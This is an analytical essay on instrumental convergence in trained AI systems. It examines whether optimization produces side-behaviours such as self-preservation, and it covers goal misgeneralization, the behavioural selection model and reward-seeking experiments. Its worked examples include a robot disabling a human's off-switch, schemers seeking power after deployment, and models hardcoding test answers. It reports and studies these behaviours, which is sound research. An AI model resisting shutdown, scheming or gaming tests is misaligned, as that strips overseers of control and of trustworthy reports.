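# Do Optimizing Systems Necessarily Develop Side-Behaviours That Help Them Reach Their Training Objective?

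## What exactly is being claimed?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, because those means help with almost any goal. The thesis began as an argument about hypothetical intelligent agents. People now also apply it to machine learning, sometimes in the much stronger form that any system optimized for a fixed objective will come to do whatever helps with that objective, whether or not its designers wanted it to. Whether this stronger claim follows depends on what "optimized", "helps" and "will" mean, and writers use all three words in more than one sense.

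### Objectives, policies and training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how machine-learning systems are usually trained. People specify an objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's parameters (the numbers inside a neural network, for instance) so that it does better on that objective. Programmers do not write the system's behaviour line by line. The training objective is a fixed quantity, either a reward to raise or a loss to lower. For example, a small simulated agent might be in a room with a key in the far corner and a locked door, behind which is a marked square. The agent earns one point for reaching the square and nothing for anything else. A side-behaviour is one that the training objective does not specify but that may help achieve it, such as picking up the key.

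A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025), a paper on automated theorem proving, defines it in the standard way, as a mapping from states to the probabilities of the available actions, written π(a | s). In the locked-door example, the state is where the agent stands and whether it holds the key. The agent might follow a policy of walking straight to the door and pushing, or one of going to the corner first.

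In supervised learning, people supply the right answers and training reduces the mismatch between those answers and the system's outputs. To train the door agent this way, someone would record a skilled player's moves and adjust the policy until it reproduced them. The agent would pick up the key because the player did. The loss would not depend on whether the door opened, so the key's usefulness would affect training only through the player's choices.

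Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and the learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the expected total reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this total as an expected sum, E[Σ R(s, a)], over the states and actions that the policy passes through. Many versions multiply each reward by a constant factor for every step it is delayed. If the factor is 0.9 and the route by way of the key takes ten steps, the point behind the door counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Walking straight to the locked door earns 0. The policy that fetches the key therefore scores higher, although nobody assigned a reward to the key.

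The key is a task-specific means, because it is useless if the marked square is on the near side of the door. If there is also an off switch that a passer-by sometimes presses, staying switched on helps the agent reach the square wherever it is. Staying switched on would also help with most other tasks that take time, so it is a general-purpose means. An agent that learns to fetch keys is good evidence that training can produce task-specific means. It is much weaker evidence that training can produce general-purpose ones such as staying switched on, because the agent may have learned about keys without learning what helps it succeed in general.

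### What counts as an optimizing system

"Optimizing system" can mean the training process, the policy it produces, or an agent that plans towards a goal. Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" only for a system that internally searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. This definition includes a learning algorithm, which searches through parameter settings, but excludes a bottle cap, because a person designed it to keep water in the bottle and nothing inside the cap does any searching.

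A trained policy, like the bottle cap, can be the product of optimization without optimizing anything itself. The door agent might follow a two-line table that sends it to the corner when it lacks the key and to the door when it has the key. Other policies choose actions by planning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Its example is PlaNet, which generates many candidate action sequences at each step, predicts where each would lead using a learned model of its environment, and estimates the reward along the way using another. The paper adds that a single neural network could do something similar implicitly, and that how far existing networks do so is an open question.

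The difference becomes visible when circumstances change. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting keys helped with the training objective. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agent competently went on collecting keys, although most of them no longer opened anything. An agent planning to open boxes would have had no reason to collect the surplus keys, so even if this agent was planning, it was not planning towards its training objective.

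An argument about planners therefore applies to trained policies only if training produces a planner and the planner's goal is the training objective, or close enough to it that the same means would serve both.

### Where the argument comes from

The modern argument starts with *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. In it, the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro identified several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His list includes self-improvement, self-protection, acquiring resources, and protecting the system's own goals against change.

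Omohundro's best-known illustration is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argues that the robot will resist being turned off, because it can't play chess while it is off, and will try to get more computing power, because that would improve its play. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, whether engineers build it from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Under this definition, every system in the argument is a planner from the start.

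Omohundro also argued that systems would become more like ideal planners over time. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and others can exploit it. A system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and remove such flaws until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory, with a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). It would then protect that function, though he allowed exceptions. An agent might add a taste for retaliation to its goals to deter attackers.

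The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its name and standard wording. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources as means that serve a wide range of ends. Self-preservation can help because, if a goal extends into the future, an agent that still exists then can often do something to achieve it. Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro about the pressure towards perfect rationality, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies has little to gain from removing them all. He also allows that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own, and that one without easy ways to acquire resources may do better not to seek them.

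Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarised the case for self-preservation with the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. In 2019 this example became central to a public argument on Facebook, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The argument began when Yann LeCun, then Facebook's leading AI scientist, posted an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence does not by itself generate a drive to dominate, so machines would have one only if people built it in.

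Russell answered with a toy Markov decision process, a model in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the human would switch the robot off with probability p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero. Russell concluded that the agent will "necessarily" press the button as part of the optimal solution, without any built-in survival instinct.

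The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that pressing the button has no downside. Zador objected that attacking humans invites retaliation. If retaliation would stop the coffee with probability r, pressing earns 1 − r and is the better choice only when r is smaller than p. Russell replied, correctly, that his model contained no such risk. LeCun's main objection was that designers would add safeguard terms to the objective, as carmakers add brakes. A penalty larger than the value of the coffee does remove the incentive to press. Russell replied that companies had already put wrong objectives into powerful systems, such as social media platforms that maximized clicks. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher who moderated much of the exchange, thought the main question was whether people can handle the gap between their written objectives and their actual values.

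So the two sides were closer on the logic than the tone of the thread suggests. LeCun insisted that he understood the argument and thought it relevant only where designers had left out every safeguard. One exchange late in the thread, however, concerns the meaning of "optimizing system". Russell wrote that the worry applies to any system that operates by optimizing a fixed, known objective, which he thought included nearly all AI at the time. LeCun answered that people train such systems in advance, and that the systems then carry out their task without regard to the objective. He was describing a policy that has already been trained, whereas Russell meant a system that pursues the objective as it acts.

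LeCun's description no longer fits every system. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes "language agents", in which a user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model draws up a plan, and software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. These systems do plan, but their goal comes from the user's request and may be entirely different from the language model's training objective.

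### From "would help" to "is likely to be pursued"

Bostrom's formulation of the thesis has two halves. The first states that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. The second concludes that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) splits the thesis at this point, calling the first half Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is a claim about what would help an agent, and it does not entail Goal Pursuit, which is a prediction about what agents will do.

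Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. It does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law, and he will not give these up even for a large gain.

Bostrom links the two halves of the claim by arguing that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognize its instrumental reasons and act on them. Intelligence does not close Thorstad's gap between what would help an agent and what it will pursue, though, because the man outside the bank already recognizes what the money would do for him. A better reply on Bostrom's behalf is that the coffee robot has no scruples, since its reward has only one term and nothing in it weighs against the button. If an agent really does maximize a single quantity, whether it pursues something helpful mostly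 depends on what that would require and what else the agent could do. But training need not produce agents of that kind, as the key collector illustrates.

Many arguments about catastrophe need an even stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue such means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. For example, most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and very few try to rule the world. Evidence that a system seeks a modest amount of some resource therefore adds very little support to the claim that it would seek world domination.

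Other writers place the thesis at different points on this scale. Thorstad notes that several recent authors state it only as a claim about usefulness, then assume or argue that agents will pursue what is useful. Tarsney reads it as describing a "default tendency" among agents that are at least instrumentally rational, meaning they choose suitable means to their ends. He also observes that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is such a means, since the existing theorems rest on specific assumptions about goals and environments.

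### Four claims of increasing strength

For a system that comes out of training, Goal Pursuit itself needs dividing, because an incentive can exist without training ever acting on it. That gives a ladder of four claims:

1. **Useful.** The behaviour would raise the chances of success. The key opens the door.
2. **Incentivized.** The behaviour improves the score on the training objective once all its costs are counted. If touching the key cost two points and the square still paid one, the key would open the door as well as before, and fetching it would lower the score.
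3. **Produced by training.** The trained policy does it, and does it because training favoured it. An agent that explores at random may never happen to carry the key to the door. It then never earns the point, and the learning algorithm has no success to reinforce, however large the incentive.
4. **Necessary.** Every system optimized for a fixed objective must develop side-behaviours because they help. This is the necessity claim. One system that trains successfully without developing any is enough to refute it.

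Omohundro's later summary of his argument makes the weakest of these claims. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) tells a chess player who cannot play when turned off that "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off." This is sound advice, but it predicts the behaviour only of agents that follow sound advice. Russell makes the second, stronger claim with his coffee robot, but only for one particular model. He uses "necessarily" to describe the best possible policy in that model, which leaves open whether a given training run would find it.

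Each claim on the ladder can be made with "can", "tends to" or "must". One training run in which a system learns to protect itself is enough to show that systems *can* do so. The claim that they *tend to* is about frequency, so it is incomplete without a population: most goals one could write down, most goals people do write down, or most training runs on one goal. The answer can differ between these populations. The claim that systems *must* learn to protect themselves allows no exceptions.

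Authors often switch between these strengths. Omohundro writes in his abstract that the drives appear in advanced systems of any design, but in Memphis he spoke of "almost every" sufficiently powerful system. Bostrom writes in his abstract that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of goals *will* pursue similar intermediate goals, but in the thesis itself that *many* are *likely* to. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems, goes in one paragraph from what capable systems "might develop" to goals that appear "regardless of final objectives". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's argument that optimizing a reward function will "inevitably" produce misaligned AI, because nobody can write every relevant caveat into one. His claim is about the limits of human specification, and could be true even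 if particular side-behaviours were rare. By contrast, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), which tests a language model at successive stages of training, treats the thesis as conditional from the start, holding that capability and goal-directedness may make such behaviours useful under some conditions.

"Must" is also ambiguous. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) borrows Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity, on which something is necessary *if* a given end is to be achieved. If the only way to the square is through a locked door, the agent must have the key to get there. This is true even of an agent that never learns to pick up the key and so fails. The coffee line has the same form, since a robot must be running to fetch coffee. The claim that the robot must come to defend its power supply goes further.

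Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" also distinguishes his position from the necessity claim. If a system were penalized for resisting shutdown and learned to leave its off switch alone, his thesis would still hold, because the penalty would count as counteracting the drive. The same system would be a counterexample to the necessity claim, because an objective that includes the penalty is still a fixed objective.

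## How can training produce a behaviour that nobody asked for, and what can stop it?

There are two ways an agent can come to fetch a key without being directly rewarded for it. Training may have made the behaviour more frequent because it was followed by better scores. Alternatively, the agent may have a goal and predict that fetching the key would help achieve it. The two kinds of agent behave identically in a familiar room but can behave differently once the room changes. Different obstacles can also prevent each kind from developing.

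### Selection and planning

Training selects among variations in behaviour. An untrained agent wanders, so on some attempts it happens to pick up the key before it reaches the door. Those attempts score better on average, and the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make whatever the agent did in them more probable. After enough repetitions, the agent fetches the key almost every time. This can happen without any part of the system representing the door, the square behind it or the reason the key matters.

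A planning agent has a goal and some way of predicting the consequences of its actions. It predicts that the door will stay shut if it walks straight there and that it will succeed if it fetches the key first, so it fetches the key. It can do this on its first attempt, before it has ever been rewarded for doing so. This matters most for means that serve many different goals, such as avoiding off switches. Training can select that habit only if off switches got in the way during some training episodes, whereas a planner that knows what an off switch does could avoid the first one it meets.

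Selection can also produce a planner, if planning scores better than habits. The planner may then find side-behaviours that never occurred in training and so were never reinforced.

### How to tell them apart

One test is to change the surroundings so that the behaviour stops helping. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) did this with the key-collecting agent described earlier, which was rewarded for opening chests in a maze. The agent pursued more keys than it needed, which showed that it was not planning towards those rewards. The test could not show whether it was heading for any visible key out of habit or planning with the goal of owning keys.

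Training scores may not distinguish these possibilities. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true goal in a similar maze with a proxy goal that rewards keys as well as chests. The two goals require nearly the same behaviour on most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but on most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent pursuing the proxy takes long detours. A learning algorithm trained only on the first kind of level gets almost no information about which goal is the true one.

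The length of training episodes can have the same effect. In an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collected apples in a world with monsters, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes. In longer episodes, the monsters were often all gone after 25 steps, so the shields were no longer useful, but this agent still collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes.

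Researchers can also look inside the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of the world to plan with. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, where the agent would later move and push boxes. These classifiers did far better than others that saw only the board. The researchers could also watch plans form, and in one case the network began planning an attractive route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When they altered the activity that encoded a plan, the agent followed the altered plan.

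The last step matters most because it shows that the plans cause the behaviour. Nobody had rewarded the agent for planning, so planning is an example of a helpful side-behaviour that appeared through training. However, these plans were about pushing boxes, so they aren't evidence of whether the agent would protect itself.

### The key in numbers

Suppose an agent takes the key with probability p. If it takes the key, it succeeds 90% of the time but loses 0.1 points, so its expected score is 0.8. If it doesn't, it succeeds 30% of the time, so its expected score is 0.3. Taking the key therefore raises its expected score by 0.5, and the policy's overall expected score is 0.3 + 0.5p.

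Learning algorithms do not usually adjust p directly. They adjust an underlying number that can take any value, here the log-odds θ = log(p / (1 − p)). A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The gradient, which is the rate at which the expected score rises as θ rises, is therefore

p(1 − p) × 0.5.

The advantage is always 0.5, but the gradient depends heavily on how often the agent already takes the key. The table gives the gradient at several starting points and the number of updates the agent would need to reach p = 0.5, following the exact gradient with a learning rate of 1.

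| Starting p | Gradient | Updates needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | about 27 |
| 0.01 | about 0.005 | about 220 |
| 0.000001 | about 0.0000005 | about 2 million |
| 0 | 0 | never |

At p = 0.5 the gradient reaches its maximum of 0.125. It then shrinks again as the agent approaches certainty.

Real algorithms estimate the gradient from episodes, which makes rare behaviours even harder to learn. If p stays at one in a million, the chance that the agent never tries the key in 100,000 episodes is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. Even one success would raise the odds of taking the key only from one in a million to about 1.8 in a million, given the same learning rate and the average score as the baseline.

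An agent stuck at p = 0 has an expected score 0.5 below the best achievable, which is a regret of 0.5. A guarantee of low regret would rule out this outcome, but ordinary training doesn't provide one.

### What can stop a useful behaviour

The simplest obstacle is that the system never tries the behaviour. Most policies give every possible action some probability, so p is rarely exactly zero. But *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that, with a limited number of samples, a language model will practically never produce extremely unlikely outputs.

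A behaviour that looks unreachable at the start of training may later become reachable. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems on which a language model failed all eight initial attempts. By a cumulative count, the model later solved about 65% of them. This may be partly because eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. Training on one problem can also change behaviour on another, because the same parameters serve both. The key example leaves out this effect, so it exaggerates how isolated a rare behaviour is inside a neural network.

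The starting policy matters a great deal. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Even where the two versions' predictions differed markedly, the trained model's first choice of next token (a word or piece of a word) was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time under one training method and more than 90% under another. Training mostly reordered options that were already plausible. A language model trained on many stories about keys and doors starts with a better than one-in-a-million chance of using a key, and the same may be true of resisting shutdown.

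Training can also favour a decent option over a better one. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) analyses a choice between three options worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting from probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Under the standard update, each option's underlying number changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its value and the policy's current average. The second-best option's number initially rises more than four times as fast as the best option's, because the agent tries it more often. The policy moves towards the second-best option and needs more than 7,000 updates to escape. Convergence can take much longer in other cases, as the title of *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) indicates.

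Mei and Osband's remedy weights each update by how unexpected the action was as well as by how well it did, and training escapes much faster from the same start. The objective and the incentive are the same under both rules, so this obstacle comes from the update rule. But Mei and Osband also construct a case in which the improved rule gets stuck because different situations share parameters.

#### Delay and combinations

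In the key example, the reward comes soon after the agent picks up the key. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) lengthened this delay in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*. Their agent could pick up a key in one room, then spent a long period collecting apples for points before reaching a door that only the key would open. The standard agents in their main comparison did not learn to pick up the key reliably.

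Discounting makes an algorithm's estimates less noisy, but it also shrinks distant rewards. The team used a factor of 0.96 per step for some agents, which at 15 steps a second reduces a reward 30 seconds away to about a hundred-millionth of its value. Without discounting, the score includes all the apples, and random variation in their number hides the effect of the key. When the apple rewards varied little, even an ordinary agent without discounting solved the task.

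Hung and colleagues solved the harder version with an algorithm that uses the agent's memory. When the agent recalls the key while standing at the door, the algorithm credits part of the expected reward to the moment the agent picked up the key. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) reports a similar contrast on this kind of task. The baseline agent easily learned to collect apples worth 1 point each but did not learn to fetch the key consistently, although the door was worth 5 points. An agent with an added credit-assignment component learned both.

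The remedies from the two earlier papers struggled when success required several steps. In *Contrastive Retrospection*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested agents on tasks that required up to four keys, with a long wait between keys. Both remedies could learn the one-key version, but their performance collapsed as the number of keys grew. The new method introduced in the paper, which looks for steps that successful attempts share and failed ones lack, continued to work.

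Combinations of actions are hard to learn when each action helps only alongside the others. Suppose the door needs two keys, taking each key lowers the score by 0.05, and the agent decides on each independently. Its expected score is 0.8 with both keys, as before, 0.3 with neither, and 0.25 with only one, which can't open the door. If the agent takes the second key with probability q, taking the first changes its expected score by 0.6q − 0.05, which is negative whenever q is below about 0.083. An agent that starts by taking each key 1% of the time will therefore learn to take neither, and more episodes will only strengthen this avoidance, although taking both would raise its expected score by 0.5.

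An elaborate side-behaviour, such as gaining control of a power supply, might require dozens of steps that earn no reward or reduce it when taken alone. Selection can produce such a sequence only if the intermediate stages are rewarded, or if the system often tries the whole sequence at once.

#### Costs, penalties and constraints

A behaviour may also need capacity that the network lacks or uses for something else. Hung and colleagues gave agents a simpler task of remembering the colour of a square for about 30 seconds. An agent without an external memory did only slightly better than chance, even though it could earn the same reward for remembering as the successful agent. In a small network, useful behaviours may compete for capacity. If the door agent could learn about the key only by forgetting how to avoid a pit, and the extra falls reduced its reward by more than 0.5 per episode on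 average, training would favour ignoring the key.

Developers can deliberately remove the incentive. In the original example, a penalty of 0.5 for taking the key reduces the gradient to zero, and a larger penalty makes it negative. The effect depends on the expected penalty. If the penalty is 2 but a monitor detects the behaviour only 20% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.4, which is too small to remove the incentive.

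Another common method keeps the policy close to its starting point. Developers subtract from the score β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the original. In the key example, the odds of the behaviour under the best policy are the starting odds multiplied by e^(0.5/β). An agent that starts at p = 0.01 ends at about 0.03 if β is 0.5, at 0.60 if β is 0.1, and above 0.99 if β is 0.05. A behaviour with the same advantage can therefore stay rare or become almost universal, depending on β.

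*Sparse but Critical* gives evidence that such constraints matter in practice. After training without a KL term and with looser limits on each update, more than 83% of the language model's next-token predictions had barely changed. Under a stricter method, the figure was over 98%. The methods differed in several ways, but a comparison that changed only the upper limit on updates also found that the tighter limit kept changes to fewer places. Small changes can still have large effects. Using the more strictly trained model's token choices at fewer than 4% of positions raised the original model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from about 8% to about 25%.

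Poor exploration, delayed credit and the need for several steps mainly hinder selection. A planner with an accurate model can foresee that two keys together will open the door, even if it has never held either. Penalties and other drawbacks also affect planners, provided that the planner's goal includes them. Some objectives give no incentive for side-behaviours under either selection or planning.

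### The behavioural selection model

The same reasoning applies to motivations as well as single actions. AI safety researchers have developed this idea into the behavioural selection model. Its units are "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a system that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the system expects to lead to a particular result.

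Take a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a rating from another model, and suppose that a few of the tests are wrong. A motivation to write correct code loses points on those tests. Under the model, three kinds of motivation can do better:

- **Fitness-seeking.** The system pursues reward, or something else closely tied to whether training and deployment preserve its influence.
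- **Scheming.** The system wants some longer-term result, and scores well because this lets it keep the influence it needs to bring that result about.
- **A kludge.** The system has a collection of narrow habits and preferences that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour.

All three can earn the same reward, but according to the model, they will behave differently when circumstances change. If developers credibly offered a high reward for an action they plainly did not want, a system that pursues reward would accept. A schemer that wants to be deployed would have a reason to refuse, since accepting might lead developers to retrain it. Schemers should also tend to seek power after deployment, because power helps with most long-term aims. A kludge is harder to predict, and may keep behaving much as it did in training.

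Besides selection, the model includes "implicit priors", which are reasons why training might reach one motivation more easily than another. A single general motivation may take fewer parameters to represent than many special cases, which favours fitness-seeking and scheming. Habits may be quicker to execute, which favours kludges. Possible long-term aims far outnumber ways of wanting reward, which some people count in favour of scheming. Language models also begin with patterns learned from human text. For these reasons, the model does not predict that training will find the highest-scoring motivation. Many current systems probably finish training without learning some cheats that would have raised their scores, because they never tried them.

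*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously a wider family of similar motivations, which carry different risks. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds signs of these motivations in current systems, which write the expected test answers into their programs, train on test data and play down problems. It describes this misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", which fits a kludge of motivations at least as well as a single aim.

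The model is more useful for generating possibilities than for choosing between them. When several motivations earn the same score, the model's prediction depends on the priors, which nobody can yet measure well. It also assumes that one can judge a motivation by its score without tracing the order in which training built the system. If an early penalty taught an agent never to try a certain cheat, the agent might never discover a subtler, higher-scoring version. But the model does show that a high score is poor evidence that a system generally seeks power or other general-purpose means, because a kludge could score as well as a schemer.

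### Does reward become the goal?

Some arguments skip these alternatives and assume that a system trained on reward will want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against this in 2022. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that came before it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as those for recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button produces reward, it will not necessarily want to press it, because training has never strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed.

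Turner also rejects the argument that selecting for high reward must produce something that aims at high reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. In a maze where the only red object is the goal, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't prove the argument either, because they assume that the learner keeps trying every action, which no real-world agent could safely do.

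Turner's argument does not remove the worry about instrumental behaviour. He expects a sufficiently reflective robot to leave the button alone because pressing it would change what the robot cares about, so less rubbish would reach the bin. This is goal preservation, which Omohundro and Bostrom both list as a general-purpose means.

Critics reply that when scoring is imperfect, a policy of doing whatever scores well will score higher than a policy of completing the task, so training favours it. Turner answers that this gives a reason for training to favour such a policy but doesn't explain how training would produce it. Training can't reinforce acting on thoughts about reward if the agent never does so. In terms of the key example, he thinks p may be zero, while his critics think it is small but not zero.

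Another reply is that simple training can produce a system that tracks reward. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a network without memory learns to pull it, and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. Suppose a network with memory is trained by the same algorithm, but sees its recent rewards, and the reward moves between levers from time to time during training. This network learns to switch after pulling the wrong lever a few times, and it still does so when its parameters no longer change. It has learned a procedure for finding reward. Bush and colleagues' finding makes the general point more credible, since the system they studied learned to plan although it too was trained by a model-free algorithm. But the lever network follows reward because doing so was rewarded throughout its training, and it has learned to do so only in that game.

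Turner has since accepted part of the criticism. Language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any thoughts they have about it, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. He distinguishes this preference from finding unintended ways to pass a test, which current models often do. In support, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually nudged the company's model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in well under 1% of trials.

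The most direct evidence so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint, or saved version, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained the copies further on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader (whatever scores the model's work) preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the style its grader prefers than the second copy does, so rates of 80% and 20% would give a gap of 60 percentage points.

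This design separates causes that are hard to tell apart in ordinary observation. If the documents merely made a style more familiar, both copies would use it more, and there would be no gap. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. In two tests of honesty, whether the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task also affected the late checkpoint's behaviour much more than the early one's.

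Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew more about. In an open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, the gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. They also trained three models to favour different authorities, and on short coding tasks the method correctly identified which authority each one favoured.

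These results count against the view that reward only strengthens habits. Late in that run, the model's behaviour depended partly on what it believed would score well, so it could change its behaviour without any new reward. The results do not refute Turner's narrower prediction, because none of the tests let the model tamper with the reward signal to get reward without completing the task. The measure also counts a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues a high grade for its own sake or as a means to something else, so it cannot distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer.

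## Does every training objective reward side-behaviours?

Some objectives reward no side-behaviours. For example, a weather model could have a single parameter θ, which it outputs every day as its forecast of the next day's temperature. Training it to minimize average squared error on ten years of recorded temperatures moves θ to their average. This completely optimizes the fixed objective, and the model could do nothing else that would help. So the claim that optimizing systems necessarily develop side-behaviours is false if taken literally.

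A defender could reply that the claim applies only to more capable systems. Much larger predictors are a better test of this narrower claim, and for them it matters whether a side-behaviour would influence the outside world or only the system's own computation.

### Predictors trained on fixed data

In the first stage of training, a language model reads text that people have already written and assigns probabilities to the next token at each point. Its loss is low when it gave a high probability to the token that came next. The model's predictions do not change the rest of the text.

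Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time, and that passages about tea are easier to predict. A model that could steer the text would benefit from steering it towards tea. But if the model raises its probability for "tea" to 90%, its average loss on that word rises from about 0.67 to about 0.98, and the text still continues with "coffee" 40% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability back to 60%.

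Similarly, the objective gives a language model no incentive to seek computing power, even though more of it would help. Larger models trained on more data usually predict better, so a model that persuaded its developers to buy more computers might end up with a lower loss. But during this kind of training, the model's outputs are only scored against the recorded text and have no other effect.

### The two terms of the gradient

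Let z be a training example, θ the model's parameters, ℓ(z; θ) the loss on that example and D the distribution of examples. If D is fixed, the gradient of the expected loss is the average of the gradients on individual examples, E[∇ℓ(z; θ)].

In other cases, predictions change what they predict. For example, if a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may choose that road and congest it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described.

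The distribution then depends on the parameters, and the gradient has a second term. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derive a formula that can be written as

∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p(z; θ)],

where p(z; θ) is the probability of example z when a model with parameters θ is in use. The first term is the direct term. It measures how a small change in the parameters would alter the loss if the data stayed the same. The second is the influence term, which measures how the change would alter the loss by making some examples more common and others rarer.

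For example, suppose a regulator publishes a forecast θ of the chance that a bank will fail. Depositors react to the forecast, so the true chance is 0.2 + 0.6θ. The outcome is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

| Forecast | True chance of failure | Expected loss | Direct term | Influence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
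| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.248 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.248 | +0.08 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 | +0.40 | −0.60 |

Training moves against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the forecast. At 0.6 the forecast is slightly too high, and the direct term alone would lower it to 0.5, where it is exactly right. With both terms the gradient is −0.04, so the forecast rises until it reaches 1. The bank then fails 80% of the time, which makes the outcome easier to predict, so the forecaster's expected loss is lower than at the accurate forecast of 0.5, where it is highest.

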